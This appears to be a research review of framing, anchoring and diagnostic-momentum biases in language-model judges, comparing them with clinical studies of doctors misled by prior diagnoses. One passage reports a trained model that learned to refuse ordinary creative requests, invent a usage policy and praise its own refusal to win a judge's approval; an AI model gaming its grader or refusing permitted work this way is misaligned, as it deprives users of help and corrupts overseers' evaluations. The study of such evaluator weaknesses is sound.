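# Framing and anchoring bias in language models that grade other models

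## Language-model graders, framing, anchoring and diagnostic momentum

Developers use language models to grade the output of other models, asking whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is safe, or which of two essays is better. Human graders remain the standard of comparison, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text by fixed rules, which works poorly for open-ended answers. Developers therefore now use language-model graders to rank models on benchmarks and help train new ones.

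Psychologists have known since the 1970s that irrelevant details can shift human judgments, such as a number seen a moment earlier or the way a fact is worded. Medical researchers have studied the same weakness in doctors who receive a patient with an existing diagnosis. A model grader also receives its material with an earlier score, a label or a particular wording of the question. The issue is how much these affect its verdicts.

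### How a judge reaches a verdict

The word grader covers any model that scores or ranks a piece of work. The work itself, whether an answer, a program, a transcript or an argument, is the submission. Most graders are judges, meaning language models that receive a prompt and reply with a verdict in words or numbers. The prompt normally contains an instruction, the question that the submission answers, the submission, and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria to apply. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

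ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the submission, C is the context supplied with it (rubric, reference answers, worked examples) and ŷ is the verdict. The model takes in x and C as one stretch of text. If C includes a sentence with no bearing on the correct verdict, no separate channel keeps that sentence away from ŷ. Such a sentence is a cue.

Language-model judges give verdicts in two main formats. A pointwise judge scores one submission by itself. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is told to give its reasoning first and then a whole number from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge compares two submissions and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while rubric-based grading and educational feedback require absolute scores.

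Researchers disagree about whether pointwise or pairwise grading is safer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that a pointwise verdict cannot depend on the order of the candidates, whereas a pairwise judge is open to order effects and cannot score a single response on its own. But *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that context easily sways a single score when the judge has no reference answer, and that comparing responses directly reduces the problem.

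A reward model is trained to score how good a response is, and developers use its scores to train another model. Reward models and judges overlap. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to score responses from 0 to 9, then used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as the reward. If a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4. A cue that moves those probabilities to 70% and 30% lowers the reward to 7.3, so it can affect training even though the most likely score, which is the verdict a person would see, is still 7.

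An agentic judge can use tools to run code, query data or inspect files before it gives a verdict. You and colleagues describe it as a loop: the judge picks a check, receives the result, updates its record of the case, and either checks something else or decides. A judge without tools has to take a program's description of itself more or less on trust; an agentic judge can run the program. (Their definition is wider than the one used here, and takes in groups of judges that reassess one another's reasoning.)

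### Where developers use graders

On benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the benchmark ranks models by win rate. Newer benchmarks ask judges to check research reports and coding agents' work against the items in a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that in this setting even advanced models are substantially noisy, and weaker ones are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

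In safety evaluations, graders decide whether an answer is truthful, whether a text is toxic, and whether a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards) has extracted usable help. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose these tasks for their experiments in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* because developers often give them to graders. A model's measured alignment is the share of its responses that a grader passes as safe, honest or otherwise as intended, so it can change with the grader even when the model stays the same.

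A grader's flaws are more likely to be exploited in training, because the model is rewarded for whatever the grader scores highly. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, against a reasoning judge. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this strategy won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini-2.0-flash, partly because the submission contained a favorable verdict on itself.

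Graders are also used in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check, often by using other AI systems. A grader's error is especially serious here because there may be nobody able to notice it.

### Anchoring and framing

The standard demonstrations come from two papers by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

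Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a value or verdict seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value they have and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The starting value can even be one they worked out themselves. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

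A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are presented. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programs against it. Of 152 respondents, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another 155 respondents read the same options in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

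The lives-saved problem is an example of equivalence framing, in which the facts stay the same and the words change. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes this from emphasis framing, which draws attention to some relevant considerations over others. Question order can have this effect. In one old American survey, 36% of respondents would let Communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Druckman counts this as closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings a norm of even-handedness to mind.

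Both kinds of framing can occur in grading. Hwang and colleagues tested equivalence framing by asking judges whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. An emphasis frame might be a summary of a program's test results that opens with the two failures and mentions the eighteen passes later.

### Confirmation bias and diagnostic momentum

An anchor can be a meaningless number, such as one from a spun wheel, but confirmation bias requires a hypothesis. People with a hypothesis look for evidence in its favor, read ambiguous evidence as support, and discount what does not fit. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) place anchoring at the first weighing of information and confirmation bias after it. They were responding to an experiment in which patients suggested a serious diagnosis to their doctors.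 The doctors' judgments shifted, but a named disease is both a starting point and a hypothesis, so either bias could explain the result. Martínez and Martínez propose comparing such suggestions with neutral remarks, such as telling the doctor "you are the 47th patient today".

Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias matters because the remedies differ. Another reference point may reduce anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence. An ordinary model grader cannot search for evidence, so confirmation bias could only affect how it interprets the text it has. An agentic grader chooses which files to open, and a label could also influence that choice.

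Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of clinicians to treat a diagnostic label as more certain as it passes from one to the next. For example, a triage nurse writes "possible anxiety", a ward doctor copies it as "anxiety", and a specialist reads it as a settled diagnosis, though nobody has added a finding. Diagnostic momentum requires a series of judgments, while anchoring can happen within a single one. Either anchoring or confirmation bias could contribute at each step.

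Automated grading has similar chains. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe how a judge's score can stay in the prompt for the next call, as a tag on a revised draft or as a label passed to a later stage.

### The fixed-submission test

One test detects any of these effects. The experimenter holds the submission x fixed, varies the cue c, and compares

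P(verdict | x, c) with P(verdict | x).

The difference is the verdict shift. When the experimenter instead rewords the question from "is this toxic?" to "is this non-toxic?", the probability of "yes" to the first should equal the probability of "no" to the second.

Suppose a judge grades 100 submissions, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. It then grades them again, this time with a line saying that an earlier reviewer passed each one. In this invented example, every verdict that changes goes from fail to pass.

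| | No cue | "Earlier reviewer: pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Good submissions passed (of 60) | 54 | 57 |
| Bad submissions passed (of 40) | 10 | 19 |
| All submissions passed | 64 | 76 |
| Correct verdicts | 84 | 78 |

The verdict shift is 12 percentage points. Three of the changes are helpful flips, in which the cue turns a wrong verdict into a correct one, and nine are harmful flips, which do the reverse. Severity, the share of good submissions that the judge fails, falls from 10% to 5%. Leniency, the share of bad submissions that it passes, rises from 25% to 47.5%. Changes like these can be invisible in the overall pass rate. If a mixture of cues made the judge fail ten good submissions and pass ten bad ones, the verdict shift would be zero despite twenty harmful flips.

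Language-model judges are partly random, so the experimenter needs probabilities rather than single answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for every combination of model, text, condition and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the judges answer with a single token, A or B, and the probability comes directly from the model's output. Each of these judges saw every item under six conditions, which combined two answer orders with three rubrics.

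### When a shift is an error

A cue, by definition, has no bearing on the correct verdict. Whether an earlier reviewer's verdict counts as a cue depends on where it came from.

A judge might read a submission and put the chance that it is good at 60%. An earlier reviewer, whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, passes 90% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones. If that reviewer passed this submission, Bayes' rule gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%, and a judge that stayed at 60% would be ignoring evidence. If the earlier verdict came from a coin toss, the judge should stay at 60%.

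If a second reviewer of the same quality also passed it, working independently of the first, the chance rises to about 97%. If the second reviewer simply repeated the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 87%. A judge that counts that repeated verdict as a second vote is overconfident, which is roughly what goes wrong in diagnostic momentum.

Informative anchors can help people. Martínez and Martínez note that clinicians make more accurate estimates when given a real base rate as a starting point. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge similar findings for human raters whose individual scores are noisy. They therefore drew the prior scores in their own study at random, so that these carried no evidence about the text.

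They did not tell the judges this, however. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched a wheel spin to produce their number, while these judges saw what looked like a real earlier evaluation. A shift in the verdict therefore shows that it depends on the earlier score, but is weaker evidence of bad reasoning, since a judge might sensibly give some weight to an earlier evaluation. The dependence is still a problem for a developer who wanted an independent second opinion.

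Wording can carry evidence too. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, notes that a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, may be hinting at a preference. Similarly, the question "is this toxic?" might suggest somebody suspects it is. In an experiment, presenting every item under both wordings removes the hint.

### Other biases of model graders

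Framing and anchoring are two of many biases in language-model judges. Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve judge biases, including the three most familiar: position (favoring an answer because of where it appears), verbosity (favoring longer answers) and self-enhancement (favoring the judge's own output). They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude-3.5 and Qwen2-72B, all of which now have successors. For nine of the biases, they report a robustness rate, the share of choices that stayed the same when they changed the input to test for that bias.

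| Bias | What changes | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Order of the answers | 57–83% unchanged |
| Verbosity | Length, without added quality | 88–98% unchanged |
| Compassion-fade | Names of the models that wrote the answers | 84–88% unchanged |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer | 61–79% unchanged |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail about the author | 71–88% unchanged |
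| Fallacy-oversight | Faulty reasoning steps | 92–99% unchanged |
| Authority | A fake citation | 66–87% unchanged |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | 65–80% unchanged |
| Diversity | The author's stated identity | 68–91% unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought | An instruction to reason step by step | Accuracy up 0.8–7% |
| Self-enhancement | Whether the judge wrote the answer | Own answers scored 17% lower to 9% higher |
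| Refinement-aware | The answer's revision history | Score 5% lower to 2% higher |

These rates need a baseline, because the judges sometimes chose differently when given the same prompt again. On the preference data used to test for position, compassion-fade, bandwagon, distraction, authority and diversity biases, they repeated their own choices only 86–93% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its choices when model names were the cue and 85.6% with no cue, so the names had no visible effect on it. Claude-3.5 kept 61% of its choices when told that most people preferred one of the answers, against 91.5% on a plain repeat, so noise is a less likely explanation for the bandwagon result. The rates also don't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

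## What hospital records and experiments with clinicians show

### Diagnosis momentum in the emergency department

The idea of diagnostic momentum comes from Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician who began cataloguing biases in medical diagnosis in the early 2000s. He calls it "diagnosis momentum". Frye, Adewale and colleagues (2018) describe a typical case in *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs*. A 23-year-old woman had suffered six headaches in two and a half weeks. She had no history of migraine, but emergency doctors labeled the headaches migraines and treated them with the usual drugs, which helped. A CT scan and an MRI found nothing. On her latest visit, a doctor near the end of a shift medicated her again and handed her over as "a migraine, medicated, discharge pending improvement".

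The next doctor found her drowsy and attributed this to the drugs. Hours later she was still drowsy, and her family noticed she was giving wrong answers about her history. The doctor ordered another scan, which showed a sinus infection that had spread into her eye socket, with signs of meningitis. She had a stroke a week after admission but recovered most of her abilities.

The migraine label was reasonable at first, given the clear scans and the response to treatment. It caused harm later because it was a ready explanation for a new symptom. But we can't know from a single case whether the woman would have had the scan any sooner without the label.

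Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, collected 30 diagnostic failures from two emergency departments and reviewed each with the doctor responsible. They identified anchoring in 16 cases, and diagnosis momentum and confirmation bias in 10 each. Anchoring appeared early in the sequence of biases, at an average position of 1.7, compared with 4.3 for diagnosis momentum and 5.1 for confirmation bias. This order is consistent with an early impression that later hardens, but the definitions make it likely anyway, since a diagnosis can't gain momentum before someone has made it.

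Croskerry and Campbell describe all these biases as only "probable". They knew from the start that every diagnosis had failed, and they had no correct diagnoses for comparison. Doctors presumably also anchor on early impressions that turn out to be right, so finding anchoring in half of the failures does not show how often anchoring causes a diagnosis to fail.

### A triage note in 108,000 emergency visits

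Hospital records include successes as well as failures. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) used records from 104 hospitals and clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to study 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs that needs different treatment.

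Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. This was usually something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits the nurse also mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF". Every patient in the study already had a diagnosis of heart failure on record, so the longer note gave the doctor no new information about the patient's medical history.

Ly and colleagues compared visits with and without the mention. They adjusted for age, sex, race, the severity and duration of the heart failure, and several risk factors for clots, such as recent surgery, cancer and an earlier embolism. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that a cautious doctor who worked with a particular nurse would not distort the result. The adjusted figures were as follows.

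| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given BNP, a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for embolism and found fewer of the clots during the visit. The 30-day embolism rates were nearly equal with and without the mention, which suggests that it carried no information about who had a clot. If nurses had tended to write "CHF" for patients whose hearts really were the problem, those patients would have had fewer embolisms and needed fewer tests.

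This check is somewhat imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the patients with the longer note could have had a risk about a fifth lower than the others. Even that would not fully justify a one-third cut in testing. The count also includes only diagnosed embolisms. If doctors kept under-testing these patients for the rest of the month, the patients' true rate would be higher than 1.2%, and the lower testing would be harder to justify.

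The evidence for delayed diagnosis comes from very few patients. The longer note appeared in roughly 4,400 visits, and doctors found embolisms during about two of them (an unadjusted rate of 0.05%). At the rate for the other visits, they would have found about eleven. Even when the note did not mention heart failure, doctors found about four-fifths of the embolisms only after the visit, though some of these may have formed later. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes only a little to delayed diagnosis overall.

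The note may not have caused the difference. A patient who thinks her heart trouble has returned may tell both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor could be responding to her rather than to the note. The nurse may also know that a patient has come in with heart failure many times before. The records left out some signs that a doctor can see, such as swelling in both legs, which points to heart failure, or coughing up blood, which points to a clot. The equal 30-day rates make it harder to argue that doctors tested less because the risk was lower, but they can't show that the doctors got the idea from the note.

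### Experiments with a suggested diagnosis

Random assignment solves this problem, because the researcher decides who receives the label. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, simulated a patient using a mannequin with a pulse and a speaker through which an experienced doctor answered questions. Each participant assessed the same patient, a man with chest pain who was having a heart attack. He said his family physician had sent him to the hospital urgently. The groups differed only in what the family physician had supposedly called the problem: a medical emergency, a heart attack, or a pulmonary embolism.

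Of the 52 medical students who heard no diagnosis, 48 recognized the heart attack, as did 49 of the 52 who heard the correct diagnosis. Of the 52 who heard "pulmonary embolism", only 14 recognized the heart attack, and 31 concluded that it was an embolism. Meyer and colleagues then ran the experiment with 44 physicians. Of the 21 who heard no diagnosis, 20 were correct, compared with 15 of the 23 who heard the wrong one.

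This is a large effect, especially since participants in the wrong-diagnosis groups had an extra minute to answer. The physician result is imprecise, however, because it rests on one wrong answer against eight. The researchers also stopped the trial halfway because the difference had crossed a preset threshold, a practice that tends to exaggerate effects. Most of the physicians would have caught the mistake soon afterwards. In the wrong-diagnosis group, 21 of 23 physicians either named the heart attack or ordered the heart tracing that would have revealed it, compared with only 28 of the 52 students.

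The physicians' actions followed the suggestion. More than half of those who had heard "embolism" ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17% of the others. They were also more likely to examine the patient's legs, where such clots often start (35% against 5%), and much less likely to give nitroglycerin, a drug for heart-related chest pain (21% against 76%). Among the students who had heard the wrong diagnosis, those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the answer right. Many of the students had shown on an earlier questionnaire that they knew these are typical features of a heart attack, but those who knew were not noticeably more likely to ask.

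Second opinions on skin biopsies are closer to grading with an earlier score in view. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a trial in which 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 slides of skin growths, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, and diagnosed the same slides again at least a year later. In the second round, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis for a random subset of the slides. That diagnosis was always either more or less severe than the participant's own earlier one. For the remaining slides, the researchers told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

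Pathologists sometimes change their minds without prompting, so the slides that came without a diagnosis serve as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis after seeing one, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe diagnosis after seeing a milder one. A ratio of 1.52 could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 61%. Participants who had earlier described themselves as "not at all influenced" by other people's diagnoses showed a similar pattern. According to the University of Washington's account of the trial, participants tended to switch to a wrong diagnosis even on slides they had first diagnosed correctly.

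The trial used only diagnoses that conflicted with the participant's own. In ordinary practice, a first opinion is often correct, and seeing it can help. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, a study of 100 skin biopsies, found that second opinions improved accuracy by similar amounts whether or not the second pathologist knew the first diagnosis.

One experiment found almost no harm from a wrong suggestion. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns in Rotterdam six written referral letters. Two letters suggested a correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible but wrong one, and two only described the complaint. Forty-four interns finished, and the researchers analyzed data from 39. The average accuracy score was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57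 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, but chance could easily produce these differences. The interns did list fewer possible diagnoses after a suggestion, averaging 1.52 when it was correct and 1.42 when it was wrong, compared with 1.85 without one.

The results for individual letters are erratic. All 12 interns who read the heart failure letter without a suggestion got it right, compared with only 11 of the 16 who read it with the correct suggestion. This difference is probably noise. Still, an effect as large as the one among Meyer's students would have shown up in a study of this size.

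Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately than experienced ones and are therefore harder to mislead. This doesn't fit well with the simulator experiment, in which the students did far worse than the physicians. The difference in format may be a better explanation. The letters contained all the evidence the interns would get, whereas Meyer's participants had to ask for theirs, and a wrong diagnosis could stop them from asking the question that would have corrected it.

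A suggestion from a family physician also deserves some weight, depending on how often that physician is right. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* tested whether a run of correct suggestions makes people more willing to accept the next one. As the title indicates, it did not. So even when relying on a colleague is sensible, people may give too much weight to unreliable colleagues or too little to reliable ones.

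### Experiments with wording, order and random numbers

The studies so far all involve a named diagnosis. Evidence that clinicians respond to presentation alone is thinner.

Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia a written case of pulmonary embolism. One version opened with textbook terms such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer language, such as "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110 bpm". Physicians who read the first version were more likely to list embolism among their three leading diagnoses. Among the 32 who listed it, the odds of ranking it first were 13.6 times as high for those who read the first version (confidence interval 2.2 to 85.9). Half of the physicians had only 62 seconds to read the case, but the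 time limit made no clear difference to whether they listed embolism.

The interval is so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment included a second case, a lung disease that only 9% of the physicians identified in either version, so the framing result comes from one vignette. Monick and Zhang describe the two versions as identical in content, but "recent surgery" in one and "past surgical history of cholecystectomy" in the other are not obviously the same fact. The frame pushed physicians toward the intended diagnosis, so the result shows that they were sensitive to presentation, but not that this sensitivity harms patients.

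A misleading fact can do harm when it comes early. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases. Some cases included a striking but irrelevant detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a man whose real problem was cirrhosis of the liver. The students' average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end, and 0.11 when it came at the beginning, though the gap between the end and beginning positions was within the range of chance. With the detail at the beginning, they also read faster, spending 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues take this as a sign of premature closure, settling on a diagnosis and giving the remaining evidence less attention. However, they had told the students to work as quickly as possible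 and that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged this behavior.

Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency anaesthetic scenario*, found no framing effect in a simulated handover between doctors. They recruited 34 doctors in South Africa with a diploma in anesthesia and had each take over a simulated patient on a ventilator. A plug of mucus then blocked the breathing tube. Half of the doctors had read a handover that described the patient as previously healthy, and half had read that he was a poorly controlled asthmatic. The researchers expected the mention of asthma to delay the correct diagnosis, because an asthma attack can look similar. The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

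That figure was also the maximum possible, because the patient's oxygen level began to fall at 120 seconds and the simulation ended at 360. At least half of the doctors in each group therefore reached the time limit, so the medians couldn't show any further delay. The other measurements differed slightly in the expected direction, but all the differences were compatible with chance. Nine of the 17 doctors who had read about asthma considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of the 17 in the other group, and the asthma group took about twice as long to try clearing the tube by suction. The trial is weak evidence against framing effects. It also didn't test framing alone, since asthma is a relevant fact about a patient who can't breathe and only one group received it.

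Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment to test an anchor that carries no information. They asked 385 people to read about Steve, a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash, and rate his pain from 0 to 10. Some participants first spun an online wheel that the researchers had rigged to stop at 8 or 2. The median rating was 8 after the high number and 6 after the low one. It was 7 both for people who spun a wheel of letters and for people who spun no wheel.

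The participants were members of the public paid a dollar each online, so the result is only weak evidence of what clinicians would do. The effect also appeared only among participants who thought the number had influenced them, about a third of the high-number group and a fifth of the low-number group. This is unusual, since anchoring generally also affects people who deny it. Some of the participants who thought they were influenced may have noticed that their rating was close to the number and concluded afterwards that it had influenced them.

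The people who hadn't spun the wheel at first spun it later, landed on 8, and rated Steve again, but their median stayed at 7. Lewinson and Katz cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Riva and colleagues with 423 health professionals. Professionals who had already rated a patient's headache barely changed their ratings after learning the patient's own rating, while those who learned it first tended to agree with it. People who have already committed to a judgment seem to resist a later anchor, but they can also resist good evidence, such as a patient's account of her own pain.

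### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

Researchers in these studies use "anchoring", "framing" and "premature closure" loosely for what could be the same thing. Martínez and Martínez point out that anchoring and confirmation bias can lead to the same wrong diagnosis. An experiment with patients' suggestions prompted their paper. The researchers in that experiment did not record what the doctors suspected beforehand, so nobody can tell whether a suggestion changed a judgment the doctor had already made or supplied the hypothesis that guided everything afterwards.

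The proposed comparison with neutral remarks, such as telling the doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day, would also include a group with no cue and vary whether the doctor writes down a hypothesis before or after the cue. If the number shifted diagnoses, confirmation bias could not easily explain it, because a number gives the doctor no hypothesis to confirm. But a null result in the neutral condition would be hard to interpret, because a patient number may not shift a diagnosis in any case. The wheel in the pain experiment used the same 0-to-10 scale as the answer, whereas "47" is not a point on any scale that runs from pneumonia to heart failure.

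They also suggest recording which questions doctors ask and which tests they order. Several of the studies above already have such data. The clot tests and leg examinations in the simulator experiment look like a search guided by a hypothesis, and so does the extra BNP testing in the Veterans Affairs records. Neither is conclusive, because a doctor who gave the first diagnosis too much weight would order the same tests. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their reading times, since students who skim the later evidence may have stopped thinking about the case or may be checking only whether it fits.

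The bias labels in case reviews deserve even more caution. Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which experts on diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a case contained. Croskerry and Campbell counted 16 anchoring errors and 10 momentum errors, but other reviewers might have classified them differently.

### How strong and consistent the effect is

Published estimates of how often physicians anchor vary widely. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reviewed 20 studies with 6,810 physicians. In the three studies that examined the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. One used simulated emergencies, another written accounts and the third skin biopsies, so they did not measure the same thing. The reviewers rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality. They also found at least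 one bias or influential personality trait in every study, which may partly reflect what researchers choose to publish.

The best-supported finding is that a wrong diagnosis from a colleague can lead a clinician to miss the right one. Two randomized trials with different specialties and tasks show this effect, and Veterans Affairs records of real patients fit the same pattern. The size of the effect depends heavily on the situation. Accuracy fell by 65 percentage points among students facing a simulated patient and by 30 among physicians, but did not fall among interns reading letters. Experience and easy access to the decisive evidence probably both reduce the effect, but no study here varied either one while holding the rest constant.

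The evidence for framing effects is much weaker and comes mainly from 39 physicians' responses to one vignette. Random numbers have shifted pain ratings made by members of the public, but that is not direct evidence about diagnosis.

Harm to patients is the least certain part of this evidence. Only two of the studies Saposnik and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. One of them linked more complications to physicians' tolerance of ambiguity, not to anchoring. Ly and colleagues did not know whether the delayed diagnoses led to worse outcomes. Croskerry and Campbell would object that written vignettes remove the noise and pressure of a real emergency department, and so miss much of what goes wrong there. Their objection is reasonable, but their own method can't provide the missing comparison.

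### From clinicians to model graders

A triage note resembles the metadata that can accompany a submission, such as a file name, the name of the model that wrote it, or a tag from an earlier stage of processing. Like the emergency doctor, the grader sees this information before or alongside the work itself. The Veterans Affairs study suggests a way to check whether a tag should influence the grader. A developer can compare how often submissions with and without the tag are bad. If the tagged submissions aren't bad more often, any difference in how the grader treats them is unwarranted.

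This check works only if the truth eventually becomes known. Most untreated embolisms become apparent, and Ly and colleagues could count them after 30 days. A subtle error in a long proof or a large program may never be discovered, which is common in scalable oversight.

A referral letter is more like a submission's own summary, such as a coding agent's closing statement that it fixed the bug and that all the tests pass. A judge without tools is roughly like the Rotterdam interns, since everything it will see is already on the page. An agentic judge is closer to Meyer's participants, since it has to decide which files to open and which tests to run. It can use its tools to expose a false summary, but the summary may also steer it toward the wrong files.

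The comparison understates how misleading a model's summary can be, though, because a family physician gains nothing from suggesting the wrong disease, while a model in training receives a higher reward for whatever its grader accepts. The model can learn to write summaries that win acceptance, as Liu and colleagues' model did when it praised its own refusals.

An inherited diagnosis corresponds to an earlier score left in the prompt, and the pathologists' trial is the closest medical equivalent of experiments that show a judge such a score. The trial gives some reason to expect that earlier scores will make judges too lenient in some cases and too severe in others. It gives no reason to expect an effect of the same size, because language models and pathologists reach verdicts in very different ways.

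The differences mostly make model graders easier to study than clinicians. A clinician who has seen a label can't simply forget it. The pathologists' trial left at least a year between readings, and participants might still have remembered their slides. Ly and colleagues could never observe the same visit with the other note. A developer can run a model on the same submission with and without the cue, and nothing carries over between runs unless the developer has given the model a memory. Comparing the two runs removes the confounding found in the hospital records. Someone who only looks through old grading logs and notices that submissions with a warning tag received lower scores still has the same problem as Ly and colleagues, because whoever added the tag may have had a good reason.

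Fatigue was the most common aggravating condition in Croskerry and Campbell's 30 cases, appearing in seven of them. A model does not tire over a shift, and its thousandth verdict should be as good as its first if each one starts from a fresh prompt. A model without tools also can't skim as a hurried student can, because it processes the whole prompt however the text begins. It might still give the later evidence too little weight, but rest and a slower pace can't help it as they might help a doctor.

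Model graders' mistakes are less independent than doctors' mistakes, so a majority vote corrects fewer of them. If a misleading label causes each of three doctors to get a case wrong 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be wrong about 22% of the time, and adding more doctors will reduce this further. If the label instead misleads three copies of one model on the same 30% of submissions, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, and a hundred copies would do no better. Real cases fall between these two. Doctors who read the same triage note will all be influenced by it to some extent, and copies of a model vary somewhat from run to run. But a hospital employs people with different training and habits, some of whom will doubt the label, while a developer may use a single model to grade every submission.

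## Experiments that show the grader an earlier score or verdict

Kapetanovic and colleagues, at the communications company Infobip, ran the closest test of diagnostic momentum in model graders. They modeled a workflow in which a judge rejects a draft, another model revises it, and a judge scores the revision with the old score still in the prompt.

### A random prior score on 20 fixed texts

GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced anything uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

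- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The prompt added a note that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

The text never changed. The prior score was always below the pass mark because, in this workflow, work that passes is not sent back for another round. The experiment used four temperature settings and made 100 calls for each combination, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

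| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
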